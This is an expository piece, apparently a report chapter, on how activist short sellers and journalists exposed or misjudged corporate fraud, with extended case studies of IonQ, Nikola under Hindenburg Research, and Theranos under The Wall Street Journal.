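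Share prices fell by about 1% around both kinds of article. After the pseudonymous ones, prices recovered nearly a third of the loss within five trading days, but there was no such reversal after the others. Mitts calculated that the temporary falls added up to more than $20.1 billion of mispricing. Trading in put options, contracts that pay if a share price falls, also rose unusually just before the pseudonymous articles appeared, when few people apart from the author could have known that an article was coming.

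Mitts explains the pattern with a model of reputation. Suppose investors think there is an even chance that an author is honest. An honest author is right 90% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, so investors expect the next article to be right with a probability of 70%:

- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If the article turns out to be wrong, the chance that the author is honest falls to 17%:

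- (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 0.17

A pseudonymous author with this lower credibility can start again at 50% under a new name, which an author using a real name can't do.

Mitts acknowledged that the data could not prove who had bought the options or that any particular author had intended to deceive. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, made stronger objections in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), a paper filed with the SEC. Using Mitts's data, Block found that only 359 of the 1,720 articles (20.9%) came from authors who had disclosed a short position, and that share prices did not show the reversal after those articles. Among the other articles, the reversal was concentrated in 402 published within ten days of an earnings announcement, when prices and option trading are volatile anyway. Block also reported that the reversal disappeared if the study included companies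 worth as little as $1.5 billion.

Mitts replied that some authors might have lied about their positions. Both men have a financial interest in the dispute, because Block profits from short selling and Mitts has worked as a consultant for companies that short sellers targeted. According to The Japan Times (2022), Mitts contacted one of these companies, the property company Farmland Partners, weeks after publishing the first version of the research. Mitts told the newspaper that he did not oppose short selling and that "it's important to have bears".

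Other studies give less reason to suspect activists who disclose their positions. Brendel and Ryans found no difference in outcomes between the 56 anonymous reports in their sample and the rest. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2020) measured average abnormal returns of −7% and found no evidence that the funds' public statements were manipulative. Mitts's results therefore give more reason to distrust an unknown blogger than an established short seller with a published record.

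A price recovery does not prove that a report was wrong either. In August 2019 Harry Markopolos, an analyst, accused General Electric of accounting fraud. The shares fell 11% that day and recovered after the company published a rebuttal. According to Block, a petition to the SEC that Mitts signed cited the episode as a recent example of the conduct its signers wanted to restrict. But in December 2020, Brendel and Ryans note, General Electric agreed to pay $200 million after the SEC found violations related to issues in the report.

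### Prosecutions and complaints by companies

"Short and distort" means selling a company's shares short and then spreading false information to push the price down. In 2024 the SEC and the Department of Justice charged the activist short seller Andrew Left with securities fraud, and the SEC also charged his firm, Citron Capital. In *DOJ & SEC Bring Enforcement Actions Against Short Sellers*, Gez, Levi and Stark (2024) took the charges as a sign that such campaigns were common, but charges against one short seller can't establish that. The SEC alleged that Left bought shares back immediately after telling readers to sell. Doing this can deceive readers about what the author expects, even if the criticism of the company is accurate.

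The authorities also looked at how activists raise money. Anson, an investment firm with offices in Dallas and Toronto, paid $2.25 million to settle SEC allegations that it had failed to disclose its dealings with activist short sellers. According to Investment Executive, Anson had given activists a share of its trading profits in return for advance notice of their reports. This arrangement lets activists with little capital earn more from good research, but their readers can't see who else is profiting.

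Companies have long complained about short sellers. Reuters' *Short & distort?* (2019) reported that many targets accused activist short sellers of spreading misleading information and cashing out quickly, but that cases against short sellers were rare. Lawyers told Reuters that free-speech protections made such cases difficult and that companies were reluctant to expose themselves to scrutiny.

Shares of companies that fight back have performed poorly. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* identified 266 companies that had threatened short sellers, taken action against them or accused them of wrongdoing. Over the following year, their shares trailed the market by about 2% a month. More recently, the investor website Hedge Fund Alpha counted 24 lawsuits among 906 targeted companies, and by August 2025 none of the 24 companies' shares had caught up with the S&P 500 index. These results show that the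 shares had been overpriced, but they don't establish that the short sellers' specific accusations were true.

### Claims about technology

None of these studies measures how often short sellers are right about a technology. Brendel and Ryans come closest, because they recorded what each report alleged. They found that 65% of the reports alleged accounting problems and 36% alleged product problems, but many alleged both, and they did not publish outcomes for each type of allegation.

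The outcomes Brendel and Ryans measured would be hard to apply to technology. The SEC cases they counted concern accounting, so a company whose main product did not work would count as having no severe outcome if its accounts were sound and it stayed listed and independent. An internal investigation is also less likely in such a case. Brendel and Ryans explain that directors of Delaware companies must investigate clear signs of fraud or crime, but seldom a business risk. A report that describes a technology as weak, without showing that managers lied about it, may therefore prompt no formal inquiry.

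Two studies look at innovation, though neither tests whether the accusations were true. In *The real impacts of public short campaigns*, Liu, Low and Putnins (2024) found that after a campaign, companies introduced fewer new products than similar companies did, their innovation became less productive, and their product quality declined. The researchers attributed part of the decline in new products to others withdrawing support from the company. If so, a campaign can help cause the failure it predicts. A young company that needs new investors to finish its technology could run out of money after a false report, and its collapse would then seem to prove the short seller right.

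By contrast, He, Ren and Tian (2025), in *Do Short Sellers Affect Corporate Innovation?*, found that the quality, value and efficiency of innovation improved at companies where an experiment had removed a restriction on short selling. They suggest that the threat of patent lawsuits initiated by short sellers disciplined managers. Both findings can be true, because one concerns companies that activists publicly attacked and the other concerns companies that only became easier to short. He, Ren and Tian also had the advantage of studying companies selected at random, whereas activists choose their targets, some of which would have produced fewer products even without a report.

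### Scorpion Capital and IonQ

The case of IonQ, an American quantum computing company, shows how long a technical dispute can remain unresolved. In October 2020, IonQ announced a system with 32 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. According to Alston & Bird (2025), this would have been the most powerful quantum computer available at the time. IonQ went public in September 2021 by merging with a company that was already listed.

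On May 3, 2022, the activist short seller Scorpion Capital called IonQ "a scam built on phony statements" (The D&O Diary, 2025). Scorpion said it had relied on public information and interviews with former employees, customers and quantum-computing experts, none of whom it named. IonQ disputed the report and published a longer list of alleged inaccuracies a week later. Its share price nevertheless fell about 45% in nine days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Securities Fraud Claims Based on Short Reports*.

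Shareholders sued IonQ within days of the fall in its share price, but a district court dismissed the case and the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal on April 8, 2025. The main issue on appeal was loss causation, the requirement that investors connect their loss to the exposure of a fraud. The judges did not accept that Scorpion's report had plausibly exposed one. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court objected to the report's anonymous sources, Scorpion's disclaimers about accuracy and, above all, its disclosure about tailoring quotations. The court wrote that this would let Scorpion "say just about anything and cloak it in the imprimatur of truth".

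The ruling seriously criticized Scorpion's evidence but did not decide whether IonQ's computer had performed as the company claimed. Investors saw the share price nearly halve and a lawsuit end, but almost three years after the report they still had no answer to that question. They could not check the interviews because Scorpion had not named the people it quoted. A measurement that an independent laboratory could repeat would have given them something to test.

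### Fewer activist short sellers

Hindenburg Research, the short seller that exposed Nikola, closed in January 2025. Authorities acted against several of its other targets after it criticised them. In May 2023, for example, it criticised Icahn Enterprises, Carl Icahn's investment company, partly over Icahn's personal borrowing. Fifteen months later the SEC charged Icahn and the company with failing to disclose billions of dollars in personal loans to Icahn, and they paid a combined $2 million to settle. This example comes from Hindenburg's own account of its work, which is not an independent measure of how often it was right.

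A few people produce most activist research, so each departure matters. Six of the 25 short sellers in Brendel and Ryans's study wrote 55% of the reports. One of the six was Citron Research, the publishing name of Andrew Left, whom the authorities charged in 2024.

The risks of publishing have also grown. Block describes a broad federal investigation in 2021 in which many short sellers received search warrants and subpoenas. Companies had already sued or threatened to sue after 6% of the reports in Brendel and Ryans's sample. Even an accurate report can lead to large legal bills, and in the example at the start of this section, an extra $34,000 in costs would make the investigation unprofitable.

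The IonQ ruling weakened shareholder lawsuits, a second source of pressure on companies. The Fourth Circuit limited shareholders' use of short sellers' reports in these suits, as the Ninth Circuit had already done. Lawyers who want to sue over a technology that may not work now have a stronger reason to find their own witnesses or documents first. These limits protect companies from lawsuits based on rumours, but they also make a short seller's report less likely to lead to a case in which a court can order the company to hand over its test results.

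## Hindenburg Research and Nikola

After Hindenburg Research accused the truck maker Nikola of fraud in September 2020, federal prosecutors obtained the company's internal emails and messages. Anyone can therefore compare the short seller's accusations with what the authorities later found, a comparison IonQ's investors could never make.

Trevor Milton, an entrepreneur with no formal engineering background, founded Nikola around 2015. The company planned to sell trucks that run on batteries or on fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen. It had not sold any vehicles when its shares began trading publicly in 2020.

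### The unveiling, the video and the listing

On December 1, 2016, Milton presented a prototype truck called the Nikola One to customers, possible partners and investors. "This thing fully functions and works," he told them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's 2021 indictment of Milton, prosecutors said the truck had no gears or motors and its control system was incomplete. They said staff had towed it onto the stage at night, its screens and lights drew power from an external battery and a wall outlet, and employees worked the headlights by remote control.

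Nikola never finished the truck. In 2017 another company asked to film it for a commercial, so a crew towed it to the top of a hill, released the brakes and let it roll down to a stop sign. They did this three times, after taping up a door that might have fallen off. Milton attended the filming and later told an employee to cut the footage into a short video. On January 25, 2018, Nikola posted it on Facebook with the words "Behold, the 1,000 HP, zero emission Nikola semi-truck in motion".

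Nikola went public by merging with VectoIQ, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed company that has no business of its own and exists to merge with a private one. The two companies announced the merger on March 3, 2020, and completed it on June 3. In a traditional share offering, executives can't go beyond what the prospectus discloses until forty days after trading begins. A SPAC merger has no such quiet period, and Milton promoted Nikola on podcasts, television and social media throughout. The day before the announcement, he wrote to a director that having retail investors on Nikola's side "is what prevents the stock short selling".

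Milton's claims now went well beyond the Nikola One. He said that Nikola was producing hydrogen for less than $4 a kilogram, when it had produced none. On June 9 he said that a prototype of the Badger, a planned pickup truck, existed, when the company had only sketches and computer images. Nikola's shares opened at $33.69 on June 3 and at $93.13 on June 9. According to Fortune (2021), the company was at one point worth more than $34 billion, which was more than Ford.

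### Warnings before Hindenburg's report

On June 17, 2020, two weeks after the listing, Bloomberg News reported, citing people familiar with the prototype, that the Nikola One had not worked at its unveiling. Milton had given Bloomberg an interview before the story ran, and Bloomberg released the recording two years later with *Nikola Founder’s First Fuel Cell Semi Truck Lacked a Fuel Cell*. In the interview, he conceded that the truck had no fuel cell and that essential parts of its motors were missing. He also said of the video, "we just let it coast down a road". He maintained that the truck could have driven and that Nikola had taken the parts out for safety. Prosecutors later called that explanation false.

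A news organisation therefore had the founder on tape stating the main fact about the video almost three months before Hindenburg published. The story did Nikola little immediate harm. Within about an hour, according to Gizmodo, Milton was calling for the reporter to be fired and promising to sue. He then texted a director, "Share value went up after my response."

Other warnings were already public. In April 2019 Milton said that Nikola's headquarters had 3.5 megawatts of solar panels on its roof, but two months later a local business journal reported that it had none. In November 2019 Nikola announced a battery breakthrough. The following March it sued ZapGo, the company it had planned to buy for the technology, accusing it of fraud. The lawsuit was a public record, but Nikola had not withdrawn the announcement.

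### Eleven days in September 2020

On September 8, Nikola and General Motors announced that General Motors would engineer and build the Badger and receive an 11% stake in Nikola, worth about $2 billion. Both companies' share prices rose sharply.

Two days later, Hindenburg Research's *Nikola* called the company "an intricate fraud built on dozens of lies". The report disclosed Hindenburg's short position at the start, but not its size. Nikola's shares closed down 11.33% that day, at $37.57, according to FreightWaves' *Short seller publishes blistering takedown of Nikola*. Bloomberg's *Nikola Slumps After No-Details Denial of Short-Seller Report* (2020) reported that the company denied everything on September 11 without giving specifics, and that the shares fell another 15%. Nikola issued a detailed rebuttal on September 14.

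Milton resigned as executive chairman on about September 20, according to the indictment. Bloomberg put the resignation eleven days after Hindenburg's report, which would be September 21.

The fall of about 24% in two days was far larger than the 4% average in Brendel and Ryans's study. But Nikola's shares had already lost more than half their value between June 9 and the day before the report, when they closed at $42.37, so Hindenburg did not cause the whole collapse.

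### What a reader could check

Hindenburg said it had spoken to several whistleblowers, business partners and former employees, but it named few of them. Readers could not judge how much the unnamed sources knew or what they stood to gain, and a court later counted the same weakness against Scorpion's report on IonQ. Statements from company spokespeople were easier to check. A spokesman for Powercell, a Swedish company that had once agreed to supply Nikola's fuel cells, told Hindenburg that Nikola's claims about its own technology were "a lot of hot air", and any reporter could have phoned Powercell to confirm the quotation. Checking could also count against Hindenburg, as when the engineering company Bosch, Nikola's manufacturing partner, complained that the report had taken its employee's words out of context.

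The internal messages were harder to assess. The claim about the hill was second-hand, since it came from texts in which a former employee relayed what Nikola's chief engineer had said. Hindenburg had blacked out parts of the texts to protect its source, and readers could not establish who had written them. An email telling workers to "get exposed wiring looking as nice as it can" fitted the accusation, but a company might send such an email before any trade show. Court files were better evidence because anyone could obtain them independently.

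Readers also had to take some of the photographs on trust. One showed a cable coming up through the stage into the truck's cab, but only someone who had been there could confirm when and where it was taken. Other images were public, so readers could check them. The video of the 2016 event, which recorded Milton's words, was online, and satellite pictures from August 2019 and January 2020 showed a roof without solar panels. People could still disagree about what a clear image proved. In one Nikola video, masking tape covered the supplier's name on an inverter, a part that converts electric current. Hindenburg took this as proof that Nikola was passing off the part as its own. Nikola answered that it had never claimed to have made that inverter and often hid suppliers' names from competitors.

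Readers could best test Hindenburg's account by checking the road, which it identified as a straight two-mile stretch south of Grantsville, Utah, with a steady 3% slope. An investigator parked an SUV at the top, put it in neutral and rolled for about 2.1 miles, reaching 56 miles per hour. The figures are plausible, because a 3% slope drops almost 100 metres in two miles, enough to bring a vehicle to nearly 100 miles per hour if nothing slowed it down. Anyone could compare the landscape with the video, look up the slope on a map and repeat the test in their own car.

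The test showed that Nikola could have made the film with a truck that had no motor. Until the company replied, readers still depended on the insiders for proof that this truck had no working motor.

### "In motion"

Nikola's main defence was that it had "never stated its truck was driving under its own propulsion". In its full rebuttal, in Fleet.ie's *Nikola Sets the Record Straight on False and Misleading Short Seller Report*, Nikola added that a third party had produced the footage and that newer Nikola trucks did drive. Hindenburg had already conceded that Nikola never said the truck was moving under its own power, but argued that the video clearly implied a working truck.

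The defence is weak even if the caption was literally true. US law forbids half-truths as well as false statements, and Milton had told the 2016 audience that the truck worked. He had also directed the editing of the third party's footage. The Nikola One was a "pusher" by Milton's own 2016 usage, which covered show vehicles that "don't actually function". Nikola denied that it was one, defining the word as a vehicle not designed to move under its own power.

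In its rebuttal four days after the report, Nikola also wrote that it had decided not to spend more money on making the Nikola One drive under its own power. This settled the central factual question by confirming that the truck in the video could not drive. The dispute was then about whether Milton had deceived anyone.

Nikola did better on some smaller points. Hindenburg had accused Milton of inflating a $16 million contract between an earlier business of his and the haulage company Swift to more than $250 million. Nikola cited a clause that let Swift buy up to 11,700 more systems at $20,000 each:

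- 11,700 × $20,000 = $234 million
- $234 million + $16 million = $250 million

Milton's figure was still misleading because it treated an option as an order, but it had a basis that Hindenburg's readers should have known about. Nikola was also right that it had working trucks. Prosecutors later confirmed that it had completed two prototypes of a different model, the Nikola Two, in about April 2019.

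### Paul Lackey and the $600,000

The best-documented insider is Paul Lackey, an engineer at EVDrive, a contractor that had worked on the Nikola One. He testified at Milton's trial in 2022 that the video led him to look into how Nikola had made it, and that he learned it was staged. On an anonymous social media account, @nikolainsider, he published images and accused Milton of making false statements. FreightWaves' *Nikola whistleblower enriched by short seller may get millions more* reports that Lackey also alerted the SEC and later worked with Hindenburg.

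Hindenburg gave Lackey a share of its trading profits in return for information. His share came to $600,000, according to Bloomberg's *Nikola Whistleblower Made $600,000 Off Short Sale, Jury Told*. Ted Beatty, the former Dynegy trainee, had received only a small consulting contract.

Lackey and Hindenburg also belonged to a group that filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC, which can pay informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Nikola later agreed to pay a $125 million penalty, so an award on the full sum would be $12.5 million to $37.5 million. Outsiders can't tell whether the group received an award. The SEC's award orders name neither the informant nor the company, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) explains.

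In cross-examination, Milton's lawyer pressed Lackey on the $600,000 and asked if he wanted more. "I wouldn't mind it," Lackey said. A paid source has a reason to exaggerate, so prosecutors needed evidence that did not depend on Lackey's word.

Some of the testimony came from people who had said nothing in public at the time. Elizabeth Fretheim, formerly Nikola's head of business development, testified that Milton had said false things on a July 2020 podcast about the company's ability to produce hydrogen. She feared his statements could break SEC rules, and the possible consequences made her feel "sick". But she had not wanted to contradict the executive chairman in front of customers.

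### Discovery or assembly

Before Hindenburg published its report, Lackey and others who had worked on the Nikola One knew that it could not drive, Bloomberg had reported it, and Milton had admitted it while denying that it mattered. Bloomberg says its own story prompted Hindenburg's interest. If so, Hindenburg's investigation took about twelve weeks.

In that time, Hindenburg found and tested the road used in Nikola's video, and told the public how Nikola had made it. It also telephoned Nikola's suppliers and searched court records going back to Milton's earlier businesses. Bloomberg's June story concerned one event three and a half years earlier, which Milton could explain away as a safety precaution. He could not use that excuse for missing solar panels, an abandoned battery or hydrogen that nobody had produced.

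Dyck and colleagues credited whoever set events in motion. By that method, Bloomberg would have a strong claim to credit for the prototype story and Hindenburg for the video. Both relied on insiders, and a count of who revealed each problem first could easily miss them.

Why the shares fell in September and not in June is harder to explain. Hindenburg had more evidence, but it also published two days after a famous carmaker endorsed Nikola, when many more people were paying attention. By September anyone could also check the slope of the road, whereas in June readers had to weigh one news story against a confident founder.

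### What the authorities found

Prosecutors charged Milton in July 2021. On December 21, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about its products, technical progress and commercial prospects, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021).

A jury convicted Milton of securities fraud and wire fraud in October 2022 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), finding him guilty on three of four counts (Electrek, *Nikola founder Trevor Milton sentenced to 4 years in prison for fraud*, 2023). On December 18, 2023, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, fined him $1 million and ordered him to forfeit a property in Utah (U.S. Department of Justice, *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors had asked for 11 years and Milton for probation (Fisher, *Nikola founder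 sentenced to four years in prison for fraud*, 2023).

The case against Milton included evidence that no short seller could have obtained. In June 2020 he tweeted that the Badger would have a fountain dispensing drinking water from its fuel cell. Several days later he searched the internet for "can you drink water from a fuel cell?" Milton had also described the Badger prototypes as designed from the ground up, but prosecutors found that Nikola's contractors were building them on Ford F-150 pickups.

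Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. Adler reports in *Nikola claws back $165 million from founder Trevor Milton* that the General Motors deal and another to build refuse trucks fell apart after Milton left. Hindenburg's report may therefore have contributed to the bankruptcy through the kind of withdrawn support that Liu and colleagues described, but the Nikola One had failed years before any short seller looked at it.

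President Donald Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025 and said that he "did nothing wrong". According to *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon* (Lewis, 2026), Milton and his wife had contributed more than $1.8 million to Trump's re-election effort. Prosecutors had sought more than $660 million in criminal restitution. The pardon ended that possibility and Milton's punishment, but not the civil cases. Milton has failed to overturn a $167.7 million arbitration award to Nikola, much of which stems from the company's SEC settlement. On September 9, 2026, a judge ruled that investors could continue their lawsuit against him despite the pardon.

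### What depended on the listing

Bloomberg exposed Milton's first false claim about the Nikola One in June 2020, three and a half years after he made it. The video had been online for more than two and a half years when Hindenburg explained it. Official confirmation took less time, with the SEC settlement coming 15 months after Hindenburg's report and Milton's conviction about 25 months after it.

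For most of the time that Nikola's overstatements stayed hidden, outsiders could not bet against the company. They were first able to on March 3, 2020, when the shares of VectoIQ, which already traded, became a way to invest in Nikola. Bloomberg's story appeared three and a half months after that date, and Hindenburg's report just over six months after it.

People who invested in Nikola before the merger could tour its facilities, inspect its records and question its engineers. Prosecutors wrote that these investors had more complete and accurate information and could sell at a profit while members of the public were buying because of Milton's claims. Nikola argued in its rebuttal that investors from its private years had understood what the Nikola One could do. If so, their research protected only them, since they had no reason to publish it. Meanwhile, the video of the unveiling had more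 than 1.45 million views by September 2020.

The criminal case also centred on the listing. Prosecutors said the fraud began in November 2019, when Nikola started negotiating with VectoIQ. They used the events of 2016 and 2018 mainly to show that Milton's later statements to retail investors were false. Prosecutors would have found it harder to bring a case over private share sales if the buyers had known the truth.

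If Nikola had stayed private, Bloomberg's reporters could still have interviewed people who had worked on the truck, and Lackey could still have written to the SEC. But reporters would have had less reason to investigate a start-up with no revenue, and Hindenburg would have had no trading profit to share with Lackey.

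## The Wall Street Journal and Theranos

Theranos, a California blood-testing company, never listed its shares, so traders who doubted its technology could not sell them short. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in October 2015, about two years after it began testing members of the public.

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and claimed that it could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) in the criminal case, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but only ever ran twelve on its own device, the Edison, and used other manufacturers' machines for the rest.

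### Doubters who could only stay away

Some well-informed outsiders had lost interest in Theranos years earlier. A representative of the drug company Pfizer testified that Theranos gave evasive answers to technical questions, and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Carreyrou's *Journal* article *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (2015) also noted that the largest venture-capital firms specialising in health care were not among its known investors.

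Karpoff and Lou found that doubts like these can raise short interest in a listed company and hold down its share price. Theranos was private, so people who doubted it could only decline to invest, which left the believers to set its value at $9 billion. John Carreyrou, the reporter, said in MPR News' *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018) that investors saw the tests on sale in Walgreens drugstores and assumed that Walgreens had checked them. Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule, covered the share sales, but *Private Company Fraud* (Winship, 2020) argues that such rules alone do not supply the information needed to detect a fraud.

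Two of the critics Carreyrou named had a financial reason to keep quiet. Phyllis Gardner, a Stanford medical professor, was married to a Theranos shareholder. Rochelle Gibbons had inherited shares from her husband Ian, a Theranos biochemist who had told her that "nothing was working". Theranos could not dismiss either of them as someone who would profit from a fall in its value, as companies often dismiss short sellers.

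### From the laboratory to a blogger to the *Journal*

Employees were best placed to see the problem. Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from college, ran quality controls, in which staff test a sample with a known value before they test patients' blood. She later testified that about one in four of these controls failed. Her colleague Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather George Shultz sat on the Theranos board, said that the company routinely threw out outlying results to make the device look more consistent, according to KQED.

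The most serious dispute concerned proficiency testing, an outside check that US laboratories must undergo. Several times a year, an accredited organisation sends a laboratory samples to analyse, and the laboratory passes if its results are close to the average for similar laboratories. The laboratory must test these samples the same way it tests patients' blood.

In early 2014, Theranos staff split some of the samples and ran one part on the Edison and the other on conventional machines. The results differed in tests for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer, all of which Theranos was then running on the Edison for patients. Staff asked Sunny Balwani, the company's president, which results to report. He replied that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees said he told them to report only the results from the conventional machines.

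In March 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's public-health laboratory under the name Colin Ramirez. An official answered that the practice he described sounded like "a form of PT cheating", meaning cheating on proficiency tests. The state received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Shultz also emailed Holmes on April 11, and Balwani replied by belittling his grasp of mathematics and laboratory science, according to KFF Health News. The inspection that led to federal sanctions began about 17 months after the complaint.

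In December 2014 *The New Yorker* published a profile that described Holmes as a brilliant entrepreneur but pointed out that Theranos had published no peer-reviewed research. Adam Clapper, a pathologist, wrote a sceptical blog post about the profile. Richard Fuisz, an inventor who already suspected Theranos, contacted Clapper and put him in touch with Gardner. Carreyrou told Fast Company (2018) that Clapper found their account interesting but second-hand, and passed it on to the *Journal*.

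Carreyrou had also read the profile and found parts of it odd, but he later said he was almost certain he would have done nothing without Clapper's call, according to Dark Daily. Talking Biz News' *An anonymous source helped unravel Theranos for WSJ reporter Carreyrou* reports that he then needed about two and a half weeks to reach Adam Rosendorff, who had recently left as director of the Theranos laboratory. Rosendorff began talking in February 2015.

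### How Carreyrou checked a device he could not test

Carreyrou asked to see the laboratory, but Theranos kept putting him off. Since he had no device to test, he looked for claims he could check against other people's knowledge or records.

The easiest to check was how often Theranos used the Edison at all. A former senior employee gave this breakdown for the end of 2014:

- About 15 tests ran on the Edison.
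- About 60 ran on conventional machines, with small blood samples diluted to increase their volume.
- About 130 ran on conventional machines, with ordinary samples from the arm.

The Edison therefore handled about 7% of the menu (15 ÷ 205). Three other former employees agreed that the share was small. Theranos disputed the figure of 15 but would not give its own, citing trade secrets. Its outside lawyer, David Boies, acknowledged that the company was not yet using the device for every test and said that doing so was a goal. He thereby conceded the main fact, as Nikola had in its rebuttal. The appeal court later put the number at 12, which suggests that Carreyrou's source had, if anything, overstated it.

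It was harder to show that the results were inaccurate. The split samples were the best evidence, because both machines had analysed the same material and Carreyrou could read the internal emails about them. Theranos replied that the preservatives in proficiency samples could interfere with its technology. The emails could not rule this out, since a device might in principle misread preserved samples and still read fresh blood correctly.

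Former employees also described how Theranos diluted samples, a method that outside experts could judge without seeing it used. Three former employees said dilution pushed the concentration of some substances below the range for which the conventional machines were approved. Timothy Hamill, a laboratory specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that diluting a sample creates more room for error and called frequent dilution "poor laboratory practice". Some results could be recognized as wrong without an expert; one former employee said a few potassium readings were so high that the patients would have had to be dead.

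*Don’t believe the hype* (Vesely, 2018) describes how Carreyrou looked for patients by knocking on doctors' doors in Phoenix, where Theranos sold most of its tests, and by searching the review site Yelp. One doctor told him about a patient whose potassium was close to critical in a Theranos test but normal in another laboratory's test three days later. Maureen Glunz, an estate agent, went to an emergency room after abnormal results from Theranos. The hospital found nothing wrong, and the episode cost her $3,000.

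These comparisons were weaker evidence than they appeared. Blood changes over several days, and Theranos argued that Glunz's diet and medication could explain the difference, although Hamill said that some of her values should have been fairly steady. A reporter who looks for errors will find some at any large laboratory. If a good laboratory made a serious mistake in one test out of 10,000, it would still make 100 of them in a million tests. Glunz's blood had come from a vein in her arm, so her case was evidence against the laboratory in general more than against the finger-prick technology.

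The patients' experiences showed that the employees' doubts had practical consequences, and the employees could explain why the patients' results might be wrong. Carreyrou had his sources go through the science some 20 times to make sure he understood their explanations, according to ONA Student Newsroom (2018).

### What the editors and lawyers wanted before publication

The *Journal* took ten months to publish, according to its own account in *How they did it* (2016). Rosendorff's word was not enough, so Carreyrou spent several more months finding other former employees who could confirm it, some of whom shared documents. Carreyrou said in Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022) that Shultz and Cheung were "absolutely critical" as corroborating sources.

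Carreyrou told the newspaper's lawyer, Jason Conti, about the story within weeks of first contacting Rosendorff. He explained in *When pursuing investigative pieces, Wall Street Journal reporter suggests getting legal advice* (Burns, 2018) that lawyers who hear about a difficult story at the last minute may delay it while they catch up. His editor, Michael Siconolfi, and more senior editors also followed the reporting from early on.

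The *Journal* gave Theranos ample opportunity to answer. Holmes declined interviews for more than five months, but the article printed the company's replies beside most of the allegations. The editors kept the argument simple by starting with a claim on the Theranos website and comparing it with what former employees could substantiate. The *Journal* therefore had to prove only that Theranos was not doing what it advertised, not that finger-prick testing could never work.

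### Pressure on the sources and the newspaper

Former Theranos employees had signed confidentiality agreements. Truth is a defence against a libel claim in the United States, but a true statement can still breach a contract, so the company could threaten them without showing that they had lied.

Lawyers from Boies's firm threatened Rosendorff. Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and sent lawyers to press him to name other informants. He said private investigators followed him. A stranger delivered legal papers to Cheung at her new workplace. They bore the address of a colleague she was temporarily staying with, which not even her mother knew. Carreyrou concluded someone had followed her, according to Business Insider's *From private investigators to a 5-hour meeting with superstar lawyer David Boies* (2018). Rochelle Gibbons received a letter threatening to sue her for making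 false statements and disclosing confidential information.

Theranos also pressured patients and doctors. Balwani flew to Phoenix, where some doctors said he pushed them to take back what they had told Carreyrou. Theranos asked people to sign prepared statements saying that the *Journal* had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused. A retraction that the company drafted is therefore poor evidence that the source's original statement was false.

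On June 23, 2015, a Theranos delegation of seven, including four lawyers, met with the newspaper for five hours at its offices. Boies later returned to argue against publication. Holmes separately appealed to Rupert Murdoch, executive chairman of the *Journal*'s parent company and one of the largest investors in Theranos. He did not intervene, although the story threatened his investment.

The reporting survived largely because it did not depend on any one source. If one had withdrawn, the others and the emails would have remained. Suing the newspaper would also have been risky for Theranos, because the *Journal*'s lawyers could have demanded the laboratory's test records in court. The threats worked better against individuals, who had no legal department, which is probably why some former employees spoke only on condition of anonymity.

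### What regulators and prosecutors added

CMS began inspecting the laboratory before the article appeared. BioPharma Dive dates the inspections to between September and November 2015. Cheung had written to CMS, and in a letter to Theranos, CMS (2016) called the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey". CMS was therefore responding to at least one complaint as well as deciding whether to renew the laboratory's certificate, though it did not name the complainant. The newspaper and CMS investigated the laboratory separately, with help from some of the same former employees.

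On January 25, 2016, CMS told Theranos that its practices in haematology, the testing of blood cells, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The inspectors also recorded quality-control failures on the Edison and found that the laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the device before May 15, 2014, months after it began testing the public. The inspection thus confirmed that the laboratory was unreliable, but CMS made no finding of cheating on proficiency tests, the allegation that Shultz had first reported. Theranos pointed this out in a company statement.

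To answer CMS, Theranos hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, who reviewed the Edison's quality-control data for 2014 and 2015, a review no newspaper could have forced. Das concluded that every result from the device could have affected a patient, and Theranos voided them all. Holmes later argued that voiding the results was a voluntary precaution, but the trial court implicitly found that it was not, and the Ninth Circuit let that finding stand. According to the National Law Review, CMS then revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

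Several agencies filled in matters that the first article had not covered:

| Finding or allegation | Who brought it out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Edison handled few of the tests | *The Wall Street Journal* | Former employees and Boies's answer |
| Split samples gave different results | *The Wall Street Journal* | Internal emails and former employees |
| The laboratory endangered patients | CMS | Unannounced inspection |
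| Any Edison result might be unreliable | Theranos, under pressure from CMS | Two years of quality-control data |
| Revenue in 2014 was about $100,000, not over $100 million | SEC | Its own investigation |
| Theranos staged demonstrations for important visitors | Prosecutors | Employees' sworn testimony |

In the staged demonstrations, guests watched an Edison run an empty program while staff secretly tested some guests' blood on another company's machine. Prosecutors also showed that Holmes had put drug companies' logos on favourable reports about the device without permission. Investors took those reports as independent validation.

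The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) alleged that Theranos had raised more than $700 million by deception. Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges, and Holmes paid $500,000 and gave up voting control. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges in June 2018. Fox News' *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes charged with fraud by SEC* reported that their investigation began because of the *Journal*'s articles.

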